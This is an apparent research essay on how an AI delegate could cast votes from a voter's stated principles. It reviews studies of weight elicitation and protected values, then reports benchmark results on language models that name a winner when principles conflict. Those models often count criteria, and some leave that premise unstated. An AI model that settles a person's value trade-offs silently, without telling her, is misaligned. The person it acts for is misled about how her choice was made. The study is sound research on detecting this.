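Not every divisive issue produces value conflict, either. In *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997), Alvarez and Brehm applied the same method to four racial policies and attributed the variation to uncertainty. They define ambivalence as a result of incommensurable choices, so more information can reduce uncertainty but cannot change ambivalence. A voter who can't say how much T matters to her may be uncertain or ambivalent, and whether new facts change her answer helps to show which.

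### Weights that lag behind the range

Asking people for numerical weights instead of principles removes some vagueness but introduces other errors. A weight should change with the range of outcomes it covers. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found that people adjusted their weights too little. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared several ways of asking for weights and found that people responded more to the range when the question made it explicit, as swing weights and stated trade-offs do, than when they rated importance directly.

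Suppose the legislature rewrites the housing measure to add 24,000 homes instead of 20,000, while still displacing 300 households. On the voter's original scale, H should rise from 100 points to 120, and Yes should win by 120 to 110. But if she raises H by less than half of the 20 points her own rate of exchange implies, it stays below 110, and a delegate that uses her new number without adjusting it votes no. The delegate can avoid this by calculating the new weight from a trade she has already accepted, instead of asking her to rate the principle again.

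Organisations make real decisions using questions that don't give the range of each attribute. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes the official description of an exercise for setting priorities in American organ allocation. Participants see pairs of attributes, "blood type vs. distance, for example", and decide which is more important if all else is equal. The description gives no distances, so each participant has to imagine a range of them, and the exercise combines the answers as if everyone had imagined the same range.

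### Splitting a principle in two

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same set of objectives at different levels of detail. When an objective was split into several more specific ones, people gave the parts more total weight than they gave the undivided objective.

Splitting a principle into parts can change the vote that a person's weights predict, even when her opinions stay the same. Suppose a voter gives new housing 100 points because it lowers rents and shortens commutes, and gives local control and tenants a combined 110. Her weights predict a no vote. If a questionnaire lists lower rents and shorter commutes separately, the two should share the 100 points, but she might give them 60 and 55. Housing then has 115 points, and the predicted vote changes to yes.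 A questionnaire that listed elderly tenants and families with children separately could have the opposite effect.

Whoever writes a delegate's questions can therefore bias the vote unintentionally. An interview in the voter's own words can also bias it, because people usually have more to say about subjects they know well. Someone who works in construction may state four principles about housing and one about tenants. The delegate could first ask the voter for the weight of each broad group of principles, then divide it among the principles in that group. If the group weights differ from the totals of the weights she gave item by item, the delegate can show her both, as it would with any other contradictory answers.

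### Choosing and matching

Another error arises because people answer differently when they choose between two options than when they supply the number that would make the options equal, a task psychologists call matching. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programmes to people in Israel, where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose picked the programme that would save more lives.

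Other people saw the same table with one of the costs missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who says that saving the extra 70 lives would justify a cost of up to $40 million should prefer the cheaper programme when the cost is $55 million. Only 4 per cent gave amounts that implied a preference for the programme with fewer deaths. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the more prominent attribute, here human life, counts for more in choosing than in matching. It gives people an easy reason to choose one option, whereas matching makes them consider how much of one attribute they would trade for the other.

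Even swaps and swing weights both rely on something like matching. Suppose the voter says that 10,000 new homes would exactly make up for displacing 300 households. T is then worth 50 points, No has 90 in total, and her delegate votes yes on the original measure. If the delegate had instead asked her directly whether she would accept displacing 300 households in exchange for 13,000 homes, she might have refused because displacing people seemed more serious. That refusal would put T above 65 points, and the delegate would vote no. A delegate that relied only on matched numbers would tend to vote against whichever principle she considers most prominent.

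The experiment doesn't show which answer deserves more trust. Casting a vote is a choice, so a choice question probably better predicts how she would vote. But matching makes her consider the amounts, and on reflection she may prefer the answer it gives. If the two answers are incompatible, the delegate can treat every value of T from 50 points upwards as admissible.

### When rough weights are good enough

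In many forecasting problems, the exact weights hardly affect the result. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared human judges' predictions with weighted sums of a few indicators. In one study, judges predicted the grades of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the grades. A formula that weighted every indicator equally reached 0.60, while a statistically fitted formula reached 0.57 when tested on new cases. If equal weights worked that well for a delegate's decisions, it would have little need to ask the person for weights.

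Equal weights succeed there because the indicators mostly agree. Students with high test scores tend to have good college grades too, so a formula that overrates test scores still picks mostly the same people. Consider two attributes with equal spread, and suppose a person's true weights on them are 3 and 1. How closely an equal-weight score follows her true score depends on the correlation r between the attributes:

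| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between the equal-weight score and the true score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

At a correlation of exactly −1, every option gets the same equal-weight total, so the score can't distinguish between them. Proposals on which principles conflict are at this end of the table. Options that add more homes near the stations also displace more tenants, so those that do well on H do badly on T, and the ranking depends almost entirely on the weights.

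Dawes's cases also had an external outcome, such as grades, against which to check the formula, but the voter's delegate can check only against the voter's own choices.

A high overall success rate can hide poor predictions on proposals where a voter's principles conflict. Suppose a delegate votes on 100 proposals, and the voter's principles conflict on 20 of them. If it gets the other 80 right and tosses a coin on those 20, it will be right about 90 per cent of the time without any information about how she resolves conflicts. Anyone who tests a delegate should report its accuracy separately for proposals where the voter's principles conflict.

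### Inferring weights from comparisons

In the heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues showed people pairs of hypothetical allocation policies for the United States and asked which they preferred, instead of asking them for weights. Each policy was described by six outcomes. Participants could also answer "too close to call" and add a written explanation. In one example, moving from the first policy to the second raises one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5 to 67.4 per cent and adds 0.7 life years per donated heart, but lowers the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 62.6 to 57.2 per cent.

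The program assumed a linear utility, which is an additive value function with straight-line scores. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without a restriction like this, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. The program then inferred the weights in four steps.

1. It starts with every set of six weights that are zero or more and sum to 1.
2. It asks about a pair of policies that divides the remaining sets near their centre. If the person prefers the first policy, it discards weights that put the second clearly ahead. A small margin allows for slips.
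3. After at most 30 such questions, it stops if the remaining sets are close enough together.
4. Otherwise it draws a sample from a fine grid of candidate policies, each of which would be the best one under a particular set of weights. The person's comparisons put the sample in order, and the program removes every candidate that this ordering rules out. It repeats this until it can identify a winner, whose scores give the weights.

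Of the 48 people who started, 26 finished. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The other 22 quit after an average of about eight questions. The participants came from academic communities and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so they probably had more patience for such questions than most voters would.

| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
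| Life years gained per donated heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| One-year transplant rate | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

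Biologically disadvantaged patients are those with blood type O or antibodies that make a match hard to find. Each weight covers a stated range, so the table implies trade-offs between outcomes. On the average weights, one more life year per heart is worth about 4 percentage points of survival on the waiting list, or about 15 points on the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients. Weights varied widely between people. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so some participants must have cared about this group far more than others.

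To test the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues gave each participant ten more random comparisons. The inferred weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80.0 per cent excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call". If the program drew these pairs in the same way as the earlier ones, neither policy in a pair was better on every outcome. The 80 per cent would then be the accuracy on conflicts alone, a much harder test than the one used for Dawes's formulas.

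Zilberstein and colleagues also report 93.6 per cent, but that figure counts a prediction as correct if the policy the person chose scored no more than 0.1 below the other one. It suggests that most errors happened near ties, but it doesn't measure how often a delegate would have voted as the person wanted. With the average weights, the scores of the two policies in the example above differ by about 0.08, which is within that margin even though one policy means 692 fewer deaths a year.

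For the thirteen participants who had explained at least one of their choices, Zilberstein and colleagues used three language models to predict each person's ten test answers from their earlier comparisons and explanations. These predictions could in principle reflect patterns that a linear formula can't represent, such as a threshold or a trade the person refused to make.

| Method | Accuracy across the three language models |
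|---|---|
| Linear weights alone | 82.3% |
| Language model with the comparisons and explanations | 64.6 to 73.1% |
| The same, with the linear prediction as a hint | 72.3 to 79.2% |
| Linear weights for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6 to 77.7% |

The hint came with instructions to override the linear prediction when the person's explanations contradicted it. Every model did better with the hint than without it, but none did better than the linear prediction alone.

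This is weaker evidence against language models than it looks. Thirteen people gave ten test answers each, so the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent is four answers out of 130. Two of the three models, GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, were small. The program also selected questions to help it estimate linear weights, which favours the method that uses them. The explanations were optional, and remarks typed after a comparison may contain less than a person would say in an interview about her principles. Still, a delegate that has a few dozen of someone's choices should fit weights to them. If its reading of her explanations conflicts with those weights, it should ask her rather than overrule the weights.

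Most delegates will have far fewer than 40 comparisons to work with. The program needed that many to estimate all six weights closely enough for any future policy, but reaching a supported verdict on one measure can take far fewer.

Zilberstein and colleagues also used the average weights to design an allocation policy, which provides another test of rough weights. In a simulation based on transplant data from April to December 2019, their policy achieved 95 per cent of the value possible with perfect foresight. A simpler policy, which gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years and ignored the other five outcomes, achieved 92 per cent. Ignoring five of the six weights therefore made little difference on average. But the simpler policy gave transplants to 60.8 per cent of socio-economically disadvantaged patients instead of 66.2, and to 56.2 per cent of biologically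 disadvantaged patients instead of 59.5. A participant who put most of her weight on those patients would have seen a gap much larger than three points between the two policies.

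## Experiments on protected values

The weights in the heart-transplant study let a gain on one outcome make up for a loss on another. Many people say some of their values do not allow such trade-offs. Psychologists call these protected or sacred values, and disagree about how literally to take people's claims about them. In the housing vote, whether any number of homes could justify a yes depends on how literally the delegate should take T.

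### Measuring a refusal to trade

Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, reproduce the usual question for identifying protected values. Participants read about an action, such as causing the extinction of fish species, and choose one of three answers: they do not object to it, it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or it is unacceptable however great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer counts as holding a protected value.

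The measure comes from Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997). They proposed that protected values are rules about what a person may do, rather than judgements about how good the results are. If they are right, the amount of harm should matter little to people, because destroying a small forest breaks the same rule as destroying a large one. People should also care about their own part in the harm, get angry at the idea of a trade, and tend to deny that anyone needs to make one.

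*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) summarises earlier findings that people with a protected value for forests are more likely than others to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. They also say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor what anyone else does. A voter who holds T in this way would object to displacing 60 households as much as to displacing 300, and would refuse to vote yes on a measure that was certain to pass without her. But when Baron and Spranca asked people what they would pay for various chances of saving an endangered species, the probability still affected the answers of those with protected values, though less than it affected other people's.

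Rules about one's own acts should also make people reluctant to cause a small harm to prevent a bigger one. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) described a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but kill off two other species downstream. People with a protected value for species set a lower limit on the number they would sacrifice by opening the dam. But when Baron and Leshner gave 63 people eight such scenarios, holding a protected value correlated only weakly with the limit a person set (−0.18 on average). *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) even found the opposite in environmental scenarios, where people with protected values preferred to act and more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to. The voter may likewise see T as a duty to keep tenants housed.

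### The hospital administrator

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people judge someone else who faces such a choice. They gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages care at a large hospital. In one version, he can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. This is a taboo trade-off between a life and money. In the other version, he has one liver for two equally sick boys, which is a tragic trade-off between two lives. The story also varied what Robert chose, and whether he decided quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. Each participant read one of the eight combinations. The table shows their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

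| Robert's choice | After long thought | Quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's other needs over Johnny | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny over the hospital's other needs | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 3.05 | 4.43 |

Participants were most outraged when Robert, the administrator, let Johnny die to protect the budget, however long he took to decide. When he saved Johnny, they were more than twice as outraged if he had thought hard about it first. The effect of time reversed when he had to choose between two boys' lives. Participants then preferred him to agonise over the decision, and it hardly mattered which boy he chose. Tetlock and colleagues explain the reversal with the phrase "To compare is to destroy": someone who weighs a child's life against money at length seems not to understand what a life is, but taking time to choose between two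 lives shows respect for both.

Suppose a delegate sends the voter a table, with 100 points for homes and 70 for tenants, and recommends the no vote she wanted. If only T is protected, the delegate resembles the Robert who saved Johnny after putting a price on his life. If she also protects R, the principle that no one should have to sleep on the street, and the measure sets T against R, a long and visible deliberation should reassure her. In the first case, it would be better not to calculate the points than to hide them, because hiding them would keep her from seeing a trade-off made in her name. Once the delegate has confirmed that T is protected, it can truthfully report that the measure breaches T and stop there.

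The experiment supports this advice only loosely. The story varied time and difficulty together, so either could have caused the effect. Participants were also judging a stranger's character, and they may not think a program has one.

Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people are morally offended when asked how much money their children or their loyalty to their country are worth. The questions behind even swaps and swing weights may similarly offend a voter with a protected value.

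The subject of a trade doesn't establish whether a particular person considers it taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists about five ordinary purchases, such as a house, and nine exchanges that American law does not allow, including the sale of votes and of adoption rights. Average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. But the libertarians were barely annoyed by any of them, while the Marxists disliked even some of the ordinary ones. (There were only 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists.)

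People can also discover a protected value after they have decided. Tetlock and colleagues had participants set a fire-insurance premium for a homeowner in a high-risk part of a city, then told some of them that 70 per cent of the people living there were Black. Of the 52 racial liberals who learned this, 27 lowered the premium, compared with 2 of 48 racial conservatives. The instructions mentioned that some decision-makers change their minds after learning this, which may have encouraged a few to do so. Even so, a delegate with support for a yes vote on a housing measure should tell the voter if, for example, most of the displaced tenants are over 80, because she may have a rule about this that she never thought to list.

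### When "never" gives way

Baron and Leshner suspected that many protected values are overgeneralisations that people endorse without thinking of counterexamples. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, including felling an old-growth forest and building a water system with pipes that contain lead. In 57 per cent of their answers, the students called the action unacceptable whatever the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would justify each action they had rejected in this way. The students thought of one in about half of these cases, but withdrew only about 10 per cent of their absolute answers.

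Written requests had more effect. In the experiment with 63 people, some participants had to look for exceptions to half of the items. On those items, the share of protected answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent. On the other items, it went from 46 to 47 per cent, so thinking about exceptions to one value did not make people reconsider the rest.

The kind of exception also matters. In 51 cases in this experiment, someone with a protected value looked for an exception. They found none in 18 cases. In 20, they would sacrifice some of a thing to save more of the same thing, such as one species to save several. They named a different good in only 9, and the other 4 answers were vague. The experiment had already asked about like-for-like exchanges, which may have put them in people's minds. But if the voter says she would accept evictions that prevent a larger number of evictions, the delegate still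 doesn't know how many homes would justify an eviction.

People with protected values also refused less often when the risk was small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Those who would accept a possible harm only at zero risk, or not even then, counted as having a protected value in that case. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10,000,000, they still approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent when the chance was 1 in 10. Where people had no protected value, the figures were 86 and 34 per cent.

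Some of these refusals look careless. Eleven per cent of answers were absolute even when the harm was a stomach ache for one in a million people who ate the food. The type of benefit also affected how often people gave absolute answers, which it shouldn't if no benefit could ever be enough. Thirty per cent of answers were absolute when the benefit was cheaper American wheat and higher farm profits, compared with 19 per cent when it was halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries.

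In the last experiment, with 52 people, the harm ranged from one occurrence to 125, and people were more willing to accept smaller amounts. This effect did not clearly differ between protected values and others, even though people say amounts don't matter for protected values. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest that analysts could measure the trades people accept when the harm is small or unlikely and extrapolate to larger harms, though they leave open whether people would agree to this.

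A delegate has good reason not to extrapolate from tiny risks to certain harm. Someone with a cut-off for risk would also accept a tiny chance of harm, and below the cut-off she would let her other principles decide, so her answers would vary with the benefit just as they would under a constant rate of exchange. The extrapolated figure would rarely help anyway. If the voter accepts a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of displacing 300 households for one new home, a constant rate implies only that displacing them for certain is no worse than going without ten million new homes, which doesn't settle the vote on 20,000 homes.

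### How the question directs attention

Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates the dam scenario and two similar ones. Half the students named the largest harm at which they would still act. The others answered five yes-or-no questions about each scenario, for example whether they would open the dam if doing so would kill 2 species downstream, then 6, 10, 14 and 18.

The two formats gave opposite results. Among students who named their own limit, those with more protected values set lower limits (correlation −0.57). Among students who answered the series of five amounts, those with more protected values accepted more harm to prevent the greater loss (correlation 0.38). Bartels and Medin think the open question makes people consider whether they should act at all, whereas the series suggests that some trade is expected and draws attention to the totals. They illustrate this with Daniel Kahneman's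 example of a family heirloom. An owner may be unwilling to sell at any price, but if she decides to sell, her respect for the heirloom makes her hold out for the best price. Baron objects that a student who refuses all five amounts, or accepts all five, may simply be against or for acting, regardless of the numbers.

Comparison has a similar effect. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules influenced approval of a harmful decision when people judged it alone, but that total harm influenced approval when they judged it beside the alternative. A voter might therefore answer differently if told "Yes displaces 300 households" than if told "Yes displaces 300 households and No displaces 500", and she needs the second version to know what she is choosing between. The order of questions may matter too. In Baron and Leshner's last experiment, people with protected values accepted harmful policies 36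 per cent of the time if they judged the cases first, but 18 per cent if they first answered questions about their rules, which is the order a delegate follows when it starts from a list of principles.

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people also often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. In the hospital story, Robert might point out that better doctors would save other children. In *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges*, McGraw and Tetlock (2005) attribute part of this effect to the relationship an exchange brings to mind, such as friendship or that of buyer and seller. In *From the Commercial to the Communal*, McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock studied when the language of shared obligation makes commercial strategies in religious and pharmaceutical marketing less distressing. Scenarios like these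 make the relationship more conspicuous than it would be in a real transaction, so they may exaggerate the effect.

Redescribing a proposal can add a fact or only change the tone. If the housing measure would pay for rooms for 80 people who sleep rough, the delegate should tell the voter, and a taboo trade-off may then turn out to be a tragic one. If it wouldn't, and the delegate talks about "families waiting for a home" until she agrees, her agreement mostly reflects the wording. Rewording may have little effect on the people who hold a value most firmly. Tanner and Medin found that describing outcomes as gains or losses did not affect people with strong protected values but clearly affected people with few. Ritov and Baron found that some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to obtain a gain.

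### Offers that make refusal stronger

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied protected values among people whose land and homes were in dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but some were absolutists, who would refuse however great the benefit to their people. Among settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel. About 80 per cent of the refugees took the same position on their right to return.

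A third of the participants in each experiment read a basic peace deal. In one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and take in no refugees. Another third read the same deal with an added material benefit, in this case $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The rest read the basic deal with an added symbolic concession, in which the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The basic deal already let no refugees return, so the concession changed little in practice.

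The material benefit made non-absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence against the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. In the experiments with settlers and students, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, cutting the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by about half and the odds of intense support for a violent response among settlers by three-quarters. Participants did not think these concessions made the deals more likely to succeed, so better prospects for peace do not explain the change.

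This is a problem for a delegate that tests for a veto by raising the number of homes. If T is sacred to the voter, each larger number may sound to her like a larger bribe, and her last refusal may partly be a reaction to the rising offers. Asking about a single extreme case is safer. The comparison with peace deals is limited, though, because more housing is one of the voter's own principles, not a payment from an opponent, and she has no opponent who could make a symbolic concession in return.

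### When both values rank high

People are surprisingly calm about conflicts between two protected values. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine that they were president of the United States and to choose between cuts to pairs of programmes, such as famine relief and civil-rights enforcement. The 32 who had enough values of each kind for a comparison gave one programme priority in 53 per cent of the conflicts between protected values and 57 per cent of those between ordinary ones. In two-thirds of the protected conflicts, they called neither cut immoral. But they claimed that "choices like this can always be avoided" in 23 per cent of the protected conflicts, against 12 per cent of the ordinary ones. The voter may similarly answer that the legislature should house people without evicting anyone, and she may well be right, but the ballot has only two options.

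Tetlock's value pluralism model (1986) predicts when people will weigh their values against each other. If an issue brings two values into conflict and a person ranks both high and about equal, she has to think about how they fit together. If she ranks one far above the other, she can favour it and play down the loss. The evidence for an early version came from Tetlock (1984), who coded confidential interviews with 89 members of the British House of Commons for integrative complexity, meaning how far a speaker recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. Moderate socialists scored highest, then moderate conservatives, and the extremes of both parties scored lowest.

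On this model, a one-sided answer may only mean that the voter ranks tenants well above new homes, which a large weight could represent. How easily she answers is not enough to identify a protected value either. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that sacred values can make a decision easier because they rule the trade out, and in their two experiments difficulty and negative emotion did not simply rise together. An instant refusal is a better sign of a protected value when it comes with some irritation, but the delegate still has to ask her.

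### A constraint or an opening statement?

For some people, "never" is plainly a constraint. In the survey by Ginges and colleagues, an added benefit softened opposition among everyone except the absolutists. If they had merely held strong preferences, it should have softened theirs at least slightly. People also spend more to avoid some trades. *The price of not putting a price on love*, by McGraw, Davis and colleagues, found that people buying for weddings and funerals searched less for cheaper items, were less willing to negotiate, and chose the more expensive of two equally appealing options. This doesn't show that they would pay any price, but their reluctance affected their choices as well as what they said.

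Other people say "never" without having examined that answer. The two groups of studies also sampled different people. *Protected values* research in the United States relied heavily on students and volunteers, who answered questions about dolphins and lead pipes in quick succession. *Reframing Sacred Values* contrasts this with the random samples of Israelis and Palestinians. A voter who rents near the station may be more like the settlers and refugees than like the students, but a voter who copied T from a campaign leaflet may not be.

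Even if the delegate were sure that the voter's "never" had exceptions, that would not justify a yes vote. Someone who would cut down a rainforest for a cure for cancer accepts that her value has a limit, but she has not agreed to cut it down for timber. Similarly, a voter who finds one exception to T has not said that 20,000 homes are enough to justify another.

The evidence therefore supports letting the delegate question the person's "never" before the vote but requiring it to follow that rule when it votes. Baron and Leshner define values as what people endorse on reflection, which is a good reason to invite her to reflect. But she may give way because she is tired of the questions, and talking to an AI may itself shift her priorities. The delegate should keep her original answer alongside the revised one and change the rule only if she confirms the new wording.

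### What a respectful probe would ask

A respectful probe starts with the vote that her rule implies, so that she doesn't have to defend the rule in order to keep it. It then asks for exceptions in her own words. Baron and Leshner told participants to say so if they could not imagine any, and a delegate should make that answer just as easy. It could write:

"You said no one should force out a sitting tenant. This measure would displace 300 households, so I plan to vote no. Would you accept a measure that displaced tenants in any situation? If not, I'll leave the rule as it is."

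If she names an exception, the delegate's next question should be about that exception. If she mentions preventing other evictions, the delegate can give her the forecast for a no vote. If she mentions a remote risk, it can ask what risk she would tolerate. It should ask about homes only if she brings up some other good that could justify displacing people, and then it should use the actual figure of 20,000 rather than a series of rising offers. When her answer seems to depend on the wording, the delegate can ask again in the other format, first with the measure alone and then with both outcomes side by side. If the answers still differ, it should show her both and keep the no vote unless she changes it.

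## Experiments on language models given conflicting principles

The voter's list of principles doesn't settle the housing vote. A careful delegate would tell her this or ask her a question, but a language model may pick a side without doing either. Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to measure how often models do this. They use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that lacks support in the principles the person declared. The term doesn't imply anything about what the model intends or how it reached its answer.

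### A test in which withholding a verdict is correct

Models in TradeoffBench compare two answers to a simple question, not two sides of a ballot measure. A program generates 700 tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, and writes several answers to each. Five pass-or-fail criteria take the place of principles. An answer should be correct, include two supporting facts, follow a set format, stay within a word limit and contain a required word. In one task, the question is whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers are correct, but answer A includes both supporting facts and exceeds the word limit, while answer B stays within the limit and omits one fact.

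A model that gets this pair wrong may have misread the answers, or it may have read them correctly and misapplied the rule for choosing. To isolate the second mistake, Pan and colleagues withheld the answers in the main test and gave the models only a row of results, which for this pair reads: same, A only, same, B only, same. The models didn't even see the names of the criteria. The instructions contained a complete rule:

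- If one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, it wins.
- If the answers are the same on every criterion, they are equal.
- If each answer is better on something, the result is undetermined.

The instructions also ruled out inferring weights, priorities or a majority rule. Of the 4,200 pairs, 1,345 are conflicts, in which the model should withhold a verdict. The rest are controls, including 2,566 in which one answer clearly wins and 289 in which the answers are equal. A model that always withheld its verdict would therefore fail most of the test.

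### Counting criteria

Six open-weight models took this test with reasoning switched off, so they answered without writing out intermediate steps. All six got every control right, and they named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of conflicts, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B and ran every pair again.

| Model | Named a winner, original order | Same answer won in both orders | Label A won in both orders |
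|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 | 766 |

GLM-4-9B mostly chose whichever answer was labelled A. But in 577 cases across the models, a model chose the same answer under both labels, and every time that answer was ahead on more criteria, even though the instructions forbade deciding by majority. When the criteria split evenly, no model chose the same answer under both labels. No single criterion explains the 577 choices, since the best of the five matches only 441 of them. Mistral-Small-24B named a winner only when the answer ahead on more criteria was also labelled A.

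The 577 stable choices are only about a quarter of the unsupported winners in the original order. The rest changed or disappeared when the labels changed. The pattern describes the models' outputs and doesn't establish that they count criteria internally. Still, when the models followed anything like a consistent rule for conflicts, that rule was to count criteria.

In a separate run without the rule, Pan and colleagues showed the models the full answers and asked which was "better overall", allowing a tie. In 849 conflicts, neither answer would clearly be better even if correctness mattered at least as much as the supporting facts, and the facts at least as much as everything else. The models still named a winner in 97 to 100 per cent of these. This broke no instruction, and the required format left no room to explain the choice. But a voter who asks her delegate "How should I vote?" and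 wants a one-word reply is asking the same kind of question. If the delegate decides by counting her views on each side, its answer will depend on how she happened to divide them up.

### What reasoning fixes

Switching reasoning on removed almost all of these errors. Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible combination of results on five criteria, in both orders and in three formats, and repeated each run three times. The models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 conflict presentations (21 per cent) with reasoning off, and in 2 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, they also got all 3,402 controls right. In one of the two remaining errors, Qwen3-8B overlooked a criterion. In the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B noted that the criteria split four to one but still named the majority's winner.

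The format of the results also made a large difference to models that answered at once. Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79 per cent of conflicts when the results came as a row of words, but in only 8 per cent when they came in a table with one line per criterion. A delegate that has to use a small, fast model could therefore at least put each principle on its own line.

These models had a rule to follow, but most voters will never write one. Pan and colleagues therefore tested a stronger model without a rule. They gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model with reasoning on, the full answers to 200 conflicts, each in both orders. The model had to compare the answers on each criterion and then give an overall assessment. It could explain itself, and it could answer "undetermined". In an earlier run with the rule, it withheld a verdict on all 400 presentations. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176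 of the 400, although its own comparisons showed a conflict every time.

| Criteria for each answer | Presentations | GPT-6.1-sol named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever one answer had more criteria in its favour and the model named a winner, it named that answer. GPT-6.1-sol stated a premise in only 52 of the 176 cases, most often that it was counting criteria. It left the premise unstated in 119 cases, including 52 in which it gave no explanation, and the other 5 were ambiguous. The coding was lenient, since any reason that linked the choice to a particular criterion counted as a premise.

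A delegate that treated the housing measure like a typical 2-against-1 conflict would recommend a no about two-thirds of the time, usually without telling the voter that it had counted her principles equally. That figure may not carry over, because a tenancy is very different from a word limit and gives a model more to discuss. When Pan and colleagues used real chatbot responses, judged on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported and stated its premise in 29 of them. It decided more often with these weightier criteria than with the earlier ones, and was also more open about how it decided.

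Stating the rule again brought the number of winners in reported conflicts to zero. An instruction to withhold a verdict when principles conflict therefore seems to work on a strong model, though the voter still has to supply the trade-off if she wants a vote. (The two conditions on the arithmetic tasks also differed in output format, so the rule may not deserve all the credit there.)

### Conflicts that the model does not notice

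A model can follow the rule perfectly and still pick a winner where the person sees a conflict. The chatbot responses came from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on the three criteria and then give an overall preference. In 23 of the pairs that Pan and colleagues selected, all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted and agreed which response each criterion favoured. Four models with reasoning turned on judged these pairs under the explicit rule.

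| Model | Winners named on conflicts that all four raters saw |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 16 of 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 of 46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25 of 29 |

The model reached each of these verdicts because it had scored one response as no worse than the other on any principle, and the rule then required it to name a winner. A delegate could make the same mistake with L by judging that a measure about rail stations doesn't really affect local control. It would then report a clear yes or no without mentioning a conflict. An instruction about conflicts does not prevent this, but the voter can catch the error if the delegate shows her how it scored the measure on each principle.

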